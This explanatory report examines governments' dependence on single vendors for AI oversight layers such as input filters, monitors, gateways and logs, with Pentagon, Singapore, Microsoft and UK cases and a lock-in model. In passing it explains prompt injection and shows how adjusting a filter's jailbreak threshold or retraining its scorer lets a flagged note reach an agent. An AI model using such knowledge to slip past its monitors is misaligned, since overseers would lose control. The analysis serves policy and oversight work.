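# Strategic Dependence When Governments Rely on a Single Vendor's AI Oversight Layer

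## What is an AI oversight layer, and who runs it for governments?

An AI oversight layer is the set of rules, filters, monitors, access controls and logs that limit and record what an AI system does. Governments need one because much of the AI they now use is commercial. They buy access to large language models, which are programs that learned to answer questions and write code from huge amounts of text. These models can also work as agents, operating other software to carry out a task. They make mistakes, they can obey instructions that a stranger hid in a document, and some will help with harmful requests. The oversight layer is meant to stop some of these failures before they do damage and to record the rest.

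A guardrail is a part of the layer that blocks or alters an input, an output or an action. A monitor, which may itself be an AI model, watches and raises alerts. In some deployments a private company owns the guardrails and monitors, updates them when it sees fit and can withdraw them. If one company supplies the whole layer, how much control does a defence ministry or a power company keep over its own AI?

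### One request and the five parts it meets

A power-grid operator might use an AI agent to read alarms and maintenance notes and propose changes to equipment. If a transformer runs close to its limit on a hot afternoon and an engineer asks for help, the agent might propose a 10% higher overload setting for the transformer's protective relay, which disconnects the transformer when the current gets too high. The change would keep a district supplied but could burn out the transformer.

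The engineer's message and the attached notes first go through an input filter, usually a small AI model that scores text for particular risks. GovTech Singapore, the government's technology agency, runs a filter service called Sentinel that checks for toxic language, personal data and prompt injection, which is text written to override a model's instructions. Users can adjust the score at which a filter flags a text. In a sample result from GovTech, a text scores 0.98 for "jailbreak", an attempt to get a model to break its rules, and 0.29 for being off-topic.

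Suppose one of the maintenance notes gets a jailbreak score of 0.98. A filter with a threshold of 0.95 blocks the note, but raising the threshold to 0.99 lets it through. Whoever runs the service can therefore change what the grid company's agent reads by adjusting the threshold, or by retraining the scorer so that the same note scores 0.93. The grid company sees the verdict and perhaps the score. It can inspect the scorer itself only if the maker publishes it, as GovTech Singapore did with LionGuard, a harmful-content filter it built around local speech.

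Whatever passes the filter reaches the model, which has its own rules. The developer trained it to decline certain requests, and that training is stored in the model's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its behaviour. The model might refuse to switch the relay off but still allow a 10% rise. Changing these rules means retraining the model. The developer can do that, and so can the buyer of an open-weight model, whose parameters are public and which the buyer can run on its own machines. Nobody can read the rules directly from the parameters. A developer can publish the principles it trained towards, but it takes testing to find out how well the model follows them.

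Buyers try to influence these trained rules. Biddle (2026), in *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No*, reported on a Pentagon document that called for a version of OpenAI's technology with "minimal refusal rates". OpenAI and the Pentagon said the wording came from a draft and is not in the signed contract. A government lawyer confirmed that the document was the signed version, then hours later told the reporters to disregard the confirmation. Under either account, the department had to ask the developer for the change.

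The agent's answer passes through an output filter, which works like the input filter. The answer is still only text until a gateway turns it into an action. The gateway is ordinary software that stores the passwords to the control system and a list of what the agent may do, such as read any relay and move an overload setting by up to 5% without approval. The agent has requested a 10% change, so the gateway holds the command and refers it to a human. Only the gateway's administrator can change the list, but anyone with access to the configuration can read it line by line. That probably makes the gateway the easiest part for a buyer to own and check.

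Limits like these determine what an AI system is useful for day to day. An unnamed US official told Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, that GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's AI portal, has no API access, so other programs cannot call its models. The official could not build agents there or have the AI work in an email inbox. This seems to conflict with *Classified Networks AI Agreements*, a May 2026 release from the War Department (the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense), which reports that the portal's users have built hundreds of thousands of agents. The official may have meant agents that reach systems outside the portal.

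At the grid company, the agent's proposed command waits for a supervisor's decision. The log records the engineer's message, the filter scores, the proposal and the decision. A monitor might add an alert if the agent has asked for five such changes in an hour. Whoever hosts the logs decides what goes into them, how long they are kept and who can read them. If a vendor's cloud holds the logs, the vendor may see more of them than the customer does. The human reviewers can also work for the vendor. In *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), OpenAI commits to sending security-cleared engineers to help the government and to keeping cleared safety researchers "in the loop".

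The usage policy is the contract text that sets out what customers may and may not do with the vendor's system. It does not inspect the request itself. Engineers translate it into training and filters beforehand, and someone compares the logs with the terms afterwards. If the policy forbids unsupervised changes to safety equipment, and the grid company has quietly set up a script that clicks "approve", the vendor may end the service. Vendors can often change their standard terms alone, while changes to a negotiated government contract normally need both parties' signatures.

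Standard terms are usually public, but government terms often are not. *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026) draws on more than 400 pages of contract documents that The Intercept obtained through a lawsuit. The government blacked out everything under the heading "System Oversight" in an OpenAI amendment of February 27, 2026. The documents for Google and xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, include no such section, but the government had not yet released those two companies' agreements for classified networks, which may contain one.

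In the transformer case, if an outside company runs the layer, the supervisor's decision is the only one the grid company makes itself. The vendor could change every other step, and the supervisor's screen might look the same.

### Who runs the layer

A government can leave oversight to the model's developer, buy it from a separate security company, receive it as part of an integrator's platform, or run it itself. In practice, different organizations often own different parts of the oversight layer.

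OpenAI's agreement with the Pentagon is the best-documented case of a developer that oversees its own model. The model runs only in the cloud, never on devices in the field, and behind what OpenAI calls its safety stack. OpenAI keeps full discretion over that stack, and it operates and updates the classifiers that filter acceptable from unacceptable use. The company argues that this allows it to "independently verify" that nobody crosses its red lines, among them mass domestic surveillance. Such verification would be independent of the military, but OpenAI would still be judging its own product. Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former safety engineer at OpenAI, made a related objection to The Intercept about the risk forecasts that developers owe the Pentagon under these contracts. She said a company that reports on the dangers of its own product has a conflict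 of interest. Developers do have the advantage of knowing their models best, and they can patch a filter soon after someone finds a way around it. Outsiders can't easily judge how the arrangement works in practice, because the description comes from OpenAI and the obvious section to check it against is blacked out.

Separate security companies sell guardrails and monitors that work with other firms' models. No government appears to have publicly documented using such a product to oversee its AI. The closest case is HiddenLayer, an American AI security company that won a place on a US Missile Defense Agency contract called SHIELD. This type of contract lets many firms compete for orders, so the award does not show that the product is in service. HiddenLayer describes a platform that runs inside the customer's own network with no outside connection. If so, a remote shutdown would be less of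 a risk than with a cloud service.

Large security firms have been buying up independent guardrail makers. Forrester's *Securing AI's M&A Feeding Frenzy Is On* (2025) lists eight purchases within 18 months. Their prices, some of them estimated, total a little over $2.5 billion. Palo Alto Networks paid $650 million for Protect AI and completed the deal in July 2025 (Palo Alto Networks, 2025). Cisco bought Robust Intelligence for about $500 million, and Check Point agreed to buy Lakera for about $300 million. CalypsoAI, Prompt Security, Pangea, Aim Security and Apex Security went to other large vendors. In February 2026, Check Point, Sophos, Proofpoint and Palo Alto Networks were among the firms that announced deals related to AI agents (Infosecurity Magazine, 2026). Model developers are also buying. Channel Insider's *Cybersecurity M&A Targets AI Agents and Browser Security* includes OpenAI's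 deal for Promptfoo, which tests AI applications.

A ministry can still buy a guard from a company other than the model's developer, but the seller is now more likely to be the company that already supplies its firewalls. Forrester presents this to security chiefs as good news because the new functions will be added to products they already own. It also means that one supplier can gain several kinds of control over the same customer.

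Integrators combine other companies' models with a customer's data in one product, whose access controls apply to any model running inside it. CDAO (2025), the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office, named two such products as routes to AI models: an Army workspace that runs on a platform called Ask Sage, and the Maven Smart System, a command-and-control platform that Palantir owns. By April 2026, thousands of teams across the department were using Ask Sage, according to Fortune (2026). Maven shows that an integrator's platform can stay in place when the models inside it are replaced. After the Pentagon decided to drop Anthropic's models, its technology chief, Emil Michael, told Vincent and other reporters that all the Maven work had moved to other models months before September 2026.

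Several platforms can also depend on one developer. Goodwin and Salem (2026) point out in *Can Government of and by API Still Be Government ‘for the People’?* that Anthropic's model Claude ran beneath Palantir's platforms, Microsoft's Copilot and Amazon's Bedrock, all common in the US government. An agency that used all three might have had three gateways and three sets of logs, but wherever the platforms called Claude, they shared one set of trained rules written by Anthropic.

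Among documented cases, Singapore has gone furthest towards running the layer itself. Its agencies can reach approved commercial models through PlatformAI, a government service with the Sentinel guardrails built in, according to GovInsider's *Five ways that GovTech Singapore is derisking AI development*. A companion tool, Litmus, tests applications for safety. GovTech Singapore's *What is Responsible AI?* describes a newer version of LionGuard that covers English, Singlish, Chinese, Malay and some Tamil, which a foreign vendor would have little reason to build. The state therefore controls the thresholds and the gateway, but not everything. GovTech Singapore's *Features & Roadmap* describes a guardrail library that mixes in-house and third-party filters, and the commercial models keep the rules their developers trained into them. Sentinel serves ordinary public administration, and the Singaporean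 documents contain no evidence on whether the same design would work on a military network.

### What the US military buys

In July 2025, CDAO awarded contracts worth up to $200 million each to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. That December, the Pentagon announced GenAI.mil, a portal for more than 3 million service members, civilian employees and contractors that at first offered only Google's Gemini. OpenAI's *Bringing ChatGPT to GenAI.mil* (2026) announced a custom ChatGPT for the portal in February. *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal* (Vincent, 2026) reported that it went live on August 31, together with xAI's Grok. In September, a senior official said more than 2 million people had used the portal in one week, according to *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week* (Graham, 2026).

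The portal's models have clearance for Impact Level 5, the Pentagon's grade for sensitive but unclassified data. Classified work requires a higher level, and in May 2026 the War Department announced agreements with eight companies for networks at Levels 6 and 7. Level 6 holds information up to the secret level, and Level 7 supports highly restricted data (Federal News Network, *DoD strikes deals with major tech firms to deploy AI*, 2026). Anthropic is not among the eight because of a dispute over how the military may use Claude.

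| Company | July 2025 contract | On GenAI.mil | May 2026 classified-network agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | Yes | Gemini, since December 2025 | Yes |
| OpenAI | Yes | ChatGPT, since August 2026 | Yes |
| SpaceX, the owner of xAI | Yes, as xAI | Grok, since August 2026 | Yes |
| Amazon Web Services, Microsoft, NVIDIA, Oracle, Reflection | No | No | Yes |
| Anthropic | Yes | No | No |

Michael told Vincent and other reporters that the Pentagon had made a mistake when it was "solely reliant on one model", and the War Department has pledged to build an architecture that prevents "AI vendor lock". Having more developers helps if one falls behind or withdraws, but it doesn't determine who runs the oversight, and the May announcement doesn't assign that responsibility. If every developer keeps its own safety stack, as OpenAI does, the department has several oversight layers that it doesn't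 own. If the models all sit inside one integrator's platform, the department could have eight suppliers and still depend on a single set of permissions and logs.

A bill before the Senate suggests what its sponsors think the Pentagon still lacks. Vincent (2026), in *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight*, reports that the bill would require companies with AI deals worth $100 million or more to tell the Pentagon who has access to their models' parameters and when a model has evaded its safeguards. They would have 72 hours to report a national security incident, such as a theft of those parameters, and seven days to report a serious vulnerability.

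### When reliance becomes strategic dependence

Every government relies on suppliers, mostly without harm. Reliance becomes strategic dependence only when the supply is essential, the supplier is hard to replace, and the supplier is free to act against the buyer's wishes. A grid company cannot work without transformers and may wait a long time for a new one, but the manufacturer of an ordinary transformer cannot change how it behaves once it is installed. The vendor of an online translation tool can change it overnight, but an office that dislikes the result can switch to a rival within days.

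An oversight layer can meet all three conditions at once. If the rules require the AI to be monitored whenever it runs, the AI cannot run when the layer is down. Replacing the layer means rebuilding thresholds, permissions and logs around the buyer's work. And a vendor that runs the layer from its own cloud can change or withdraw it remotely, even if the contract doesn't allow it.

How closely the Pentagon's position fits the definition is disputed. Toh and Mullins (2026) argue in an opinion essay, *The Pentagon Has a Big Tech Problem*, that the military mostly rents its AI and so has limited capacity to control or oversee the models behind operational decisions, which bears on the supplier's freedom to act. The evidence on replacement is mixed. Michael said in September 2026 that about 90% of the classified systems had moved off Anthropic's models, roughly six months after the order to remove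 them, which suggests that replacement was slow but possible. Toh and Mullins, writing in late October, still doubted that the department had found an adequate substitute. Neither account is conclusive, because Michael had reason to report success and Toh and Mullins's doubts rest partly on press reports from March.

Both accounts also concern the replacement of models. No published study appears to examine a government that put all its AI behind one company's oversight product, so the evidence is indirect. It comes from experiments on whether different AI systems make the same errors, from formal models, from the 2026 disputes over Anthropic's models, and from cybersecurity and defence software, where governments have long relied on vendor-controlled products. A cybersecurity product can be essential and hard to replace without setting limits on what its customer may do. Anthropic's usage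 terms did set such limits, but only for the company's own models.

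## How does a government become locked in to one oversight vendor?

Vendor lock-in occurs when switching costs are so high that a buyer stays with a supplier even when a rival is better or cheaper. Switching costs are everything the buyer must spend or lose to leave. *Network Effects and Switching Costs* (Klemperer, 2005) ties them to investments that a buyer made for one seller and would have to make again for the next. An oversight layer needs many such investments, and the buyer makes most of them after signing the contract.

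### What the buyer would have to rebuild

Suppose the grid company from the transformer example wants to replace its vendor after three years. Its engineers have set the input filter to block at a score of 0.95, because at 0.90 it stopped too many harmless maintenance notes. That threshold would not carry over to a rival's product, whose scorer might give the same note 0.98 or 0.70. The company would have to run both products side by side for some months to compare their decisions and set new thresholds, paying both vendors in the meantime.

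The retuning goes faster with labelled incidents, which are past alerts that staff marked as real attacks or false alarms. If those labels are stored in the old vendor's cloud, the contract determines whether the company can take them. Vendors also format their logs differently, so the company would have to rewrite its dashboards, alarms and reports to the regulator, which rely on particular fields. It must also keep the old logs readable in case of a later investigation.

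A new product must also pass a security review before it goes onto a sensitive network, and on classified networks the vendor's staff need clearances. *Avoiding Vendor Lock-In in AI Procurement* (Bright, Emeny and colleagues, 2026), an article in the journal of the International Test and Evaluation Association, points out that classification makes it harder to evaluate alternatives or to share experience between programmes. A defence buyer might never learn that a better monitor exists. The article also describes how users get used to the "quirks" of one AI model and come to trust it in a way that doesn't transfer to a new one. Analysts who have learned which of a monitor's alerts to take seriously would probably have the same trouble switching to another.

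No published study appears to have estimated the cost of switching vendors. Suppose it costs a ministry $60 million: $20 million to rewrite connectors, reports and log formats, $15 million to run two products and retune, $15 million for accreditation and $10 million for training.

### How a switching cost turns into a higher price

Suppose a rival offers an equally good oversight layer for $30 million a year, and the ministry plans five years ahead. Moving would cost $210 million, which is five years of the rival's price plus the $60 million cost of switching. That averages $42 million a year, so the current vendor can charge up to $12 million a year more than its rival without giving the ministry a financial reason to leave.

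The ceiling on the yearly premium is S/T, where S is the switching cost and T is the number of years the buyer looks ahead. This ignores discounting. A discount rate of 5% a year would raise the ceiling to about $14 million, because the ministry pays for the move now and collects the savings later.

A vendor can charge more when the buyer has a short planning horizon. An official who must recover the cost of switching within two years would accept a premium of up to $30 million a year to avoid it. The vendor can also charge more when the buyer fears the changeover. If the ministry sees a 10% chance that a badly tuned new monitor will miss an incident costing $200 million, the expected loss adds $20 million to the switching cost. Over a five-year horizon, this raises the highest premium the ministry would accept to $16 million a year.

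The vendor can also take the premium in forms other than cash. If it matches the rival's price but refuses an outside audit or pushes an unwanted update, the ministry will still stay if it values the harm at less than $12 million a year.

Vendors know this when they bid for the first contract. *Co-ordination and Lock-in*, Farrell and Klemperer's survey of the economics, describes how firms compete in advance for the power they will later have over customers. The firms use price wars, introductory offers and penetration pricing (selling cheaply at first to win customers). In the example, a vendor that expects to collect an extra $12 million a year for five years could offer up to $60 million in discounts at the start and still break even against a rival that prices evenly. If several vendors bid this way, the early discounts compensate the buyer for the later overcharge.

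Farrell and Klemperer accept that such competition can work as well as the ordinary kind and can even be fiercer, but they conclude that incompatible products more often soften competition and favour the incumbent. Governments have further reason to distrust the bargain, because a later minister has to pay for this year's discount. If the vendor takes its premium through worse terms, a cheap first year also doesn't make up for the loss of control.

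Their survey also covers network effects, where a product becomes more valuable to each buyer as other buyers join. A guardrail vendor with many customers may see a new jailbreak first and can then block it for all of them. If that advantage is large, a newcomer could struggle to win a contract even from a government that has no switching cost yet.

### Free security upgrades and one-dollar AI

Microsoft's dealings with US agencies after 2021 are the closest documented case of this kind of lock-in, because the products were security tools. After a series of cyberattacks, including the SolarWinds breach, President Biden asked technology companies for help, and Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, pledged $150 million in technical services. In 2024, the investigative newsroom ProPublica reconstructed what followed with help from eight former Microsoft employees who had worked on the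 offer.

Many federal employees used a Microsoft licence called G3. The company's advanced security tools came only with the G5 licence, which costs nearly 60% more at retail. Agencies had resisted upgrading for years, in part because they already had other vendors' products that did some of the same work. Microsoft then gave them the G5 security features free for up to a year.

Microsoft had been disappointed when few agencies took up an earlier offer, a free one-year trial of an audit tool. A former salesperson, Karan Sondhi, told ProPublica that installing new software and retraining staff is a burden even when the product is free. This time Microsoft also sent consultants, who worked inside the agencies, installed the tools and trained the staff. Microsoft thus covered much of the cost of adopting its products, but agencies would have to pay for replacing them. Its salespeople also advised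 agencies to save money by dropping competitors' products as "redundant". An agency that followed this advice would have had to buy those products again to leave Microsoft.

When the free period ended, the Defense Department and many civilian agencies began to pay. One former sales leader said paid renewals had been "the end game" from the start. Microsoft replied that its only aim was to meet an urgent government request for better security, that no purchase was guaranteed, and that agencies were free to use other vendors. Microsoft first said that the White House had reviewed the deal for antitrust problems. Tim Wu, the presidential adviser who had discussed the deal with the company by phone, denied approving anything, and Microsoft then said it had never asked for formal approval.

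Agencies refused G5 at full price, used it free for a year and then paid, as the theory of switching costs predicts. But Steve Faehl, the security leader of Microsoft's federal business, said customers had learned from the SolarWinds attack that their existing protection was too weak, and some agencies may have paid for that reason. Comparing renewals at agencies that accepted the consultants with renewals at agencies that installed the tools themselves would help separate the two explanations. The 60% price difference between G3 and G5 isn't purely a lock-in premium either, since G5 contains more and can replace other products.

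Federal agencies have since bought AI on similar terms. In August 2025 the General Services Administration, which negotiates purchases for the whole government, announced that OpenAI would supply ChatGPT Enterprise for $1 per agency for a year. Anthropic also offered Claude for $1, and Google offered Gemini for 47 cents per agency. These deals are part of OneGov, a programme under which more than a dozen technology companies discounted their products, many for a limited time, according to Washington Technology's *Transportation awards Google major contract after ‘OneGov’ deal* (2025).

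The Transportation Department's contract for Workspace, Google's office software, shows that a low entry price can help a challenger win business as well as lock in a customer. ProPublica still concluded from the Microsoft case that federal AI buyers should "be wary of freebies."

How far the warning applies depends on what an agency does during the low-priced year. Employees who only type questions into a chatbot can switch to another one in an afternoon. An agency that connects agents to its own databases, tunes the developer's filters and trains reviewers on the developer's logs has started to accumulate the kinds of costs that make up the ministry's $60 million. The first one-year terms were due to end in August 2026, so the renewals should show whether prices rise as expected.

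### The $112 million figure and what the agriculture department said

Bright and colleagues write that the US Department of Agriculture (USDA) paid $112 million more for Microsoft Office than for Google Workspace to avoid even higher switching costs. They credit the figure to the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal spending for Congress and rules on contract disputes, but GAO's published ruling does not contain it.

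GAO's ruling in *Westwind Computer Products, Inc* (2021) concerned a small New Mexico company that wanted to offer Google Workspace when USDA had asked for Microsoft products only. Westwind protested before the deadline for quotations, so GAO could not have recorded what the department eventually paid. GAO also removed the order's estimated value from the public version of the ruling.

A summary by NetChoice (2023), a trade association whose members have included Google, says the government "spent" $112 million to avoid "perceived costs to switch". This figure comes from an interested party and is not an audited cost of lock-in.

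The ruling is more useful for showing how a locked-in buyer reasons. USDA told GAO that more than 96% of its systems ran Windows and that the software served about 122,500 users and 7,500 field offices. It estimated that moving to other products would take at least three years in normal conditions and at least four with so many people working from home. Its licences were due to expire on September 30, 2021, five weeks after it asked for quotations. On those estimates, no competitor could have taken over before the licences expired, whatever price it offered.

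GAO upheld the protest because USDA had not shown that only Microsoft's products could meet its needs. The department had in effect argued that Microsoft's distinguishing feature was that USDA already used it, and GAO found this unpersuasive.

Westwind disputed the estimate too. USDA had included reinstalling every server in its research, but Westwind answered that Workspace runs in a web browser and that the department could keep Windows. GAO noted that the research had not assessed Workspace. If Westwind was right, USDA was overestimating its switching cost, and an overestimate strengthens a vendor just as a real cost does. A ministry that could switch for $20 million but believes it would cost $60 million will accept a premium of $12 million a year, when its limit should be $4 million.

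Winning the protest may have changed little. *FY26 USDA OCIO Microsoft Enterprise Software Agreement*, an entry on the contract-tracking site HigherGov, forecasts a USDA agreement worth $50 million to $100 million that includes 98,000 G5 licences. Though only a forecast on a secondary site, it suggests that the department stayed with Microsoft and took the more expensive licence.

### Licences, exit fees and the UK cloud inquiry

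Vendors can also write switching costs into the contract. GAO's *Cloud Computing* (2024) drew on interviews with officials at six randomly selected federal agencies and found that five had encountered licences restricting how they could use software in the cloud. Three agencies had to repurchase licences they already owned for their own machines. Two paid extra to run a vendor's software on another company's cloud, and three were required or encouraged by a vendor to use its own cloud. One contractor that had moved an agency's data to a vendor's cloud required payment before the agency could regain ownership of the data at the end of the contract. A similar clause in an oversight contract could make a government pay for the labelled incidents and logs that a new vendor would need.

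GAO acknowledges that six agencies are too few to generalise from. None of the six had complete guidance on how to handle such licences. The auditors attributed this partly to the agencies not making anyone fully responsible and partly to the low priority they gave the problem. GAO had found a similar gap at the Defense Department in 2023. In another review, GAO could not determine which software products 24 agencies used most or paid most for, because their licence records were incomplete. An agency with incomplete records would struggle to estimate its switching cost, let alone bargain over it.

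The UK's Competition and Markets Authority found in its *Cloud services market investigation* (2025) that fewer than 1% of customers switch cloud provider each year. Customers spent £10.5 billion on cloud services in 2024. Microsoft and Amazon Web Services each held 30–40% of the market for basic cloud infrastructure across the UK and the European Economic Area. Large customers often use more than one cloud, but most of their spending stays with a main provider.

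A low switching rate alone does not prove lock-in, because satisfied customers stay too. The CMA also relied on evidence that both leading companies had for years earned returns well above their cost of capital, and that customers faced egress fees (charges for moving data out of a cloud), incompatible features and staff skills that did not transfer. It calculated that UK customers would overpay by about £500 million a year if prices were 5% above those in a well-functioning market. The 5% is an illustration, and the CMA did not measure an overcharge.

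Incompatible features and skills seem likely to matter for an oversight layer too. Egress fees may matter less, because a ministry would have to move only its logs and settings.

The UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) found that Amazon and Google sometimes pay more for Microsoft software than some of Microsoft's own cloud customers do. A company that owns a product its rivals need can therefore make their offers more expensive. An AI developer that sells both a model and an oversight layer could do something similar by charging outside monitors more for access to the model.

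The inquiry recommended that the CMA's board prioritise investigations into whether Microsoft and Amazon have "strategic market status", a designation that allows the regulator to set binding rules for a company. The board instead accepted voluntary steps on cloud services (Kirkwood, 2026). Under the steps listed in the CMA's *Actions on cloud and business software* (2026), both companies will drop egress fees for UK customers who switch, for at least 180 days, and lower them for customers who use several clouds. The CMA saw no material progress on Microsoft's licensing and opened an investigation into Microsoft's business software in May 2026.

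In October the CMA proposed giving Microsoft strategic market status for that software. The proposal covers security software, and the CMA attributes Microsoft's strength to the barriers customers face when switching (Woollacott, 2026, *Microsoft's business software practices under scrutiny by UK markets regulator*). Microsoft disputes the assessment and says its products work alongside competing services (Salvador, 2026, *UK regulator proposes new oversight of Microsoft business software*).

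The Open Cloud Coalition, an industry group, estimated costs to the UK public sector of £60 million a year, as Adshead (2026) reports in *Overwhelming support for Microsoft SMS designation in CMA responses*. The group was arguing for the designation, so its estimate needs the same caution as NetChoice's. The CMA's *Proposed decision* (2026) sets a deadline of February 13, 2027 for a final ruling. A designation would not by itself change any customer's contract.

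### Maven and the F-35

A government does not own a system just because it paid to develop it. Toh and Mullins note that taxpayers paid to develop Palantir's Maven Smart System, which the company licenses to the US military and its allies. The platform holds data from military sensors, data brokers and the open web, and the AI tools that turn that data into targeting recommendations.

The Pentagon has changed vendors on this programme before. Google, the main partner on the original Project Maven, withdrew in 2018 after thousands of employees protested, and Palantir quickly took over the contract. A new vendor today would have to take over a platform that military forces use in real operations. Removing Claude left that platform in place, so the change offers little guidance on the cost of replacing the platform, with its permissions, data connections and trained operators. Toh and Mullins,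 who criticise this kind of outsourcing, don't estimate that cost.

The F-35 fighter has a longer record. Its maker, Lockheed Martin, built ALIS, the logistics software that tracks parts, maintenance and the condition of each aircraft. GAO reported in March 2020 that one Air Force unit estimated it spent more than 45,000 hours a year on extra tasks and manual workarounds because ALIS did not work as it should. Those hours correspond to the premium in the ministry example. By the time of the report, the Pentagon had decided to replace ALIS after years of complaints.

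GAO reviewed the aircraft again in September 2023 and found that military maintainers still lacked the technical data (manuals and repair instructions) they needed to do more of the work themselves. Data rights are the contract terms that determine whether a government may use this data or give it to another company. These rights are cheapest to obtain before the first order, while the seller still has competitors.

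An oversight layer has its own technical data, including detection rules, test sets and records of why engineers chose each threshold. A ministry without rights to this data could not ask a second company to maintain the product and would have to start again. The comparison with fighter aircraft has limits, because a fighter stays in service for decades and no other company can supply the same aircraft, while several companies sell guardrails.

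### Which costs AI coding tools may be lowering

AI coding agents can write, test and correct software with little human help, and much of the work of switching vendors is software work. In its March 2026 paper, the CMA expected these agents to reduce the engineering effort of switching clouds "at least to a degree". It also reported progress on agents that help customers move from their own machines to a cloud, and expected them to help with moves between clouds later.

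The ministry could most obviously save on the $20 million for connectors, reports and log formats. A coding agent can translate one vendor's log fields into another's and test the result against old records. If the agent cut that cost to $5 million, the switching cost would fall to $45 million and the vendor's ceiling would fall from $12 million to $9 million a year.

An agent could also replay last year's traffic through the new filter and propose thresholds, which might halve the $15 million for parallel running and retuning and bring the ceiling down to $7.5 million. It would need the old logs and labelled incidents to do this. If the vendor holds them and the contract gives the ministry no right to a copy, better coding tools won't help. Accreditation would be slower to change because officials must still decide whether to accept the new product's risks. Analysts would also still have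 to learn which of its alerts to trust.

Cheaper software development might also let a ministry build its own oversight layer instead of buying one. Klotz (2026), in *The Buy-or-Build Decision, Revisited*, argues that this will remain rare for regulated and mission-critical systems because initial development is the smaller part of a system's lifetime cost. He cites a common estimate that operation, maintenance and later changes make up 60–80%. The paper doesn't measure any actual projects, and its sources for the estimate date from 1980 to 2002, long before AI could do maintenance. Klotz himself describes early agents that detect and repair faults in running software. Coding agents may therefore reduce more of the lifetime cost than his argument assumes.

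But vendors have the same tools. Klotz expects them to raise switching costs by using AI to fit their products more closely to each customer's work. An oversight vendor could have an agent retune every threshold weekly to a ministry's traffic, which would improve the service but leave the ministry with more to rebuild if it left the vendor. A ministry that built its own layer would own the code but would still depend on an outside company for the AI that writes and maintains it, unless the ministry ran an open-weight model on its own machines.

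## Can a government check an oversight system it does not own?

A locked-in ministry may have to accept a vendor's refusal to allow an outside audit. The harm from that refusal is hard to estimate, because a ministry that can't inspect the product may never learn that a filter has stopped catching attacks. *Scaling, Lock-In, and Proxy Compliance* (Burnat and Davidson, 2026) formally models how a vendor and a locked-in buyer would behave in this situation.

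### Why a locked-in buyer checks less

The vendor moves first. It chooses its system's auditability, meaning how easily others can get evidence of what the system did, and how much to spend on harm reduction, the engineering work that makes failures rarer. The buyer sees both choices and adopts the system if its auditability meets the minimum set by procurement rules. The buyer then decides how much to monitor. If harm follows and someone holds usable evidence, a regulator can penalise the vendor and the buyer can recover part of its loss.

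Without lock-in, the buyer recovers a fraction δ of the loss. Burnat and Davidson assume that lock-in reduces this to δ/(1 + s), where s is the switching cost on an abstract scale, not in dollars. If δ is 1, a buyer with s = 1 recovers half its loss and a buyer with s = 9 recovers a tenth. The idea is that a vendor has little reason to compensate a buyer it knows can't leave.

An extra hour of monitoring costs the buyer the same with or without lock-in, but the buyer benefits only if the evidence leads to compensation. A buyer that recovers a tenth of its loss therefore stops monitoring sooner than one that recovers half.

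The vendor spends on harm reduction until another dollar of it saves less than a dollar in expected penalties. It spends less when the buyer monitors less, for two reasons. Penalties depend on evidence, so with less monitoring, preventing a failure saves the vendor less money. A safer system also attracts less monitoring, which gives the vendor another reason to improve it, but this incentive is weak when the buyer already monitors very little.

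The vendor never makes its system more auditable than procurement rules require, because doing so would cost the vendor money and produce evidence against it. Burnat and Davidson call the outcome "proxy compliance", in which the vendor meets every visible requirement but reduces harm by less than would be best for society.

In the worked example, the probability of harm is 0.6 if the vendor does nothing, and society is best off if that probability falls to zero.

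| Setting | Share of loss the buyer can recover | Buyer's monitoring | Vendor's harm reduction | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High lock-in (s = 9), no independent audit | 0.1 | 0.03 | 0.23 | 0.37 |
| Easy switching (s = 1), no independent audit | 0.5 | 0.10 | 0.33 | 0.27 |
| Easy switching (s = 1) with a strong independent audit | 0.5 | 0 | 0.60 | 0 |

In the last row, the audit has a strength of 1, and the buyer stops monitoring because no harm is left to find. Audit strength is on the same scale as the chance that evidence exists, which is about 0.21 in the first row. Burnat and Davidson prove that a strong enough audit raises harm reduction to the social optimum at any level of lock-in. In the example, a strength of about 0.42 is enough.

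Solving the model's equations for two more cases lets us compare the remedies. Expected harm is still about 0.21 with no switching cost and no audit, and about 0.19 with high lock-in and a weak audit of strength 0.2. In this example, a weak audit therefore reduces expected harm slightly more than abolishing lock-in does.

These figures are illustrative, because Burnat and Davidson set most of the cost and sensitivity terms to 1 and did not fit them to any real market. The model covers one vendor at one moment, so it leaves out rival vendors and the reputation a vendor builds over the years. The zero also depends on the assumption that each unit of effort removes the same amount of harm until none remains, and no real filter removes all harm. The direction of the effects is more informative than their size, although nobody appears to have tested even the direction on real contracts.

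Burnat and Davidson write about AI vendors in general, but the buyer's position is probably worse when the vendor sells oversight. A buyer can monitor an ordinary AI tool with a separate product, but would have to monitor an oversight layer mainly through logs that the vendor's own software writes. Some vendors have also charged extra for security logs.

The remedy may be weaker as well. In the model, an audit works even under heavy lock-in because a regulator can penalise the vendor no matter how dependent the buyer is. But if a defence ministry can punish its vendor only by cancelling the contract, lock-in weakens that threat. The vendor could then have little reason to fix a monitor even after an auditor proved that it misses a third of attacks.

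### What Britain learned from reading Huawei's code

Britain spent years checking products from Huawei, the Chinese telecoms equipment maker, at a centre that Huawei owned. Huawei opened the centre in Banbury in 2010 under an agreement with the British government. It paid for the centre and employed the engineers, who held British security clearances and examined the products that Huawei sold to UK phone and broadband companies. Officials from GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency, supervised the technical work, and from 2014 an oversight board led by a senior GCHQ official reported on the centre every year. Outside auditors checked that Huawei's headquarters was not influencing the results.

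In its first reports, the board concluded that the centre's work had sufficiently reduced the risks to national security. It lowered this to "limited assurance" in 2018 and repeated that verdict in 2019 and 2020. The board could vouch for the centre's independence and its engineers' skill, but could not promise that Britain would be able to manage the equipment's risks in the long term.

One reason was that the engineers could not show that the code they read was the code running in British networks. Programmers write source code, which a build process turns into the binary file that a machine runs. An inspector can check that the two match by building the source code again and comparing the result with the installed file. This works only if the same source produces the same file every time. When the centre tried this on Huawei products, it found wider flaws in the company's build process.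 The board concluded in its 2019 report that until Huawei fixed them, nobody could be confident that the examined source matched the installed software.

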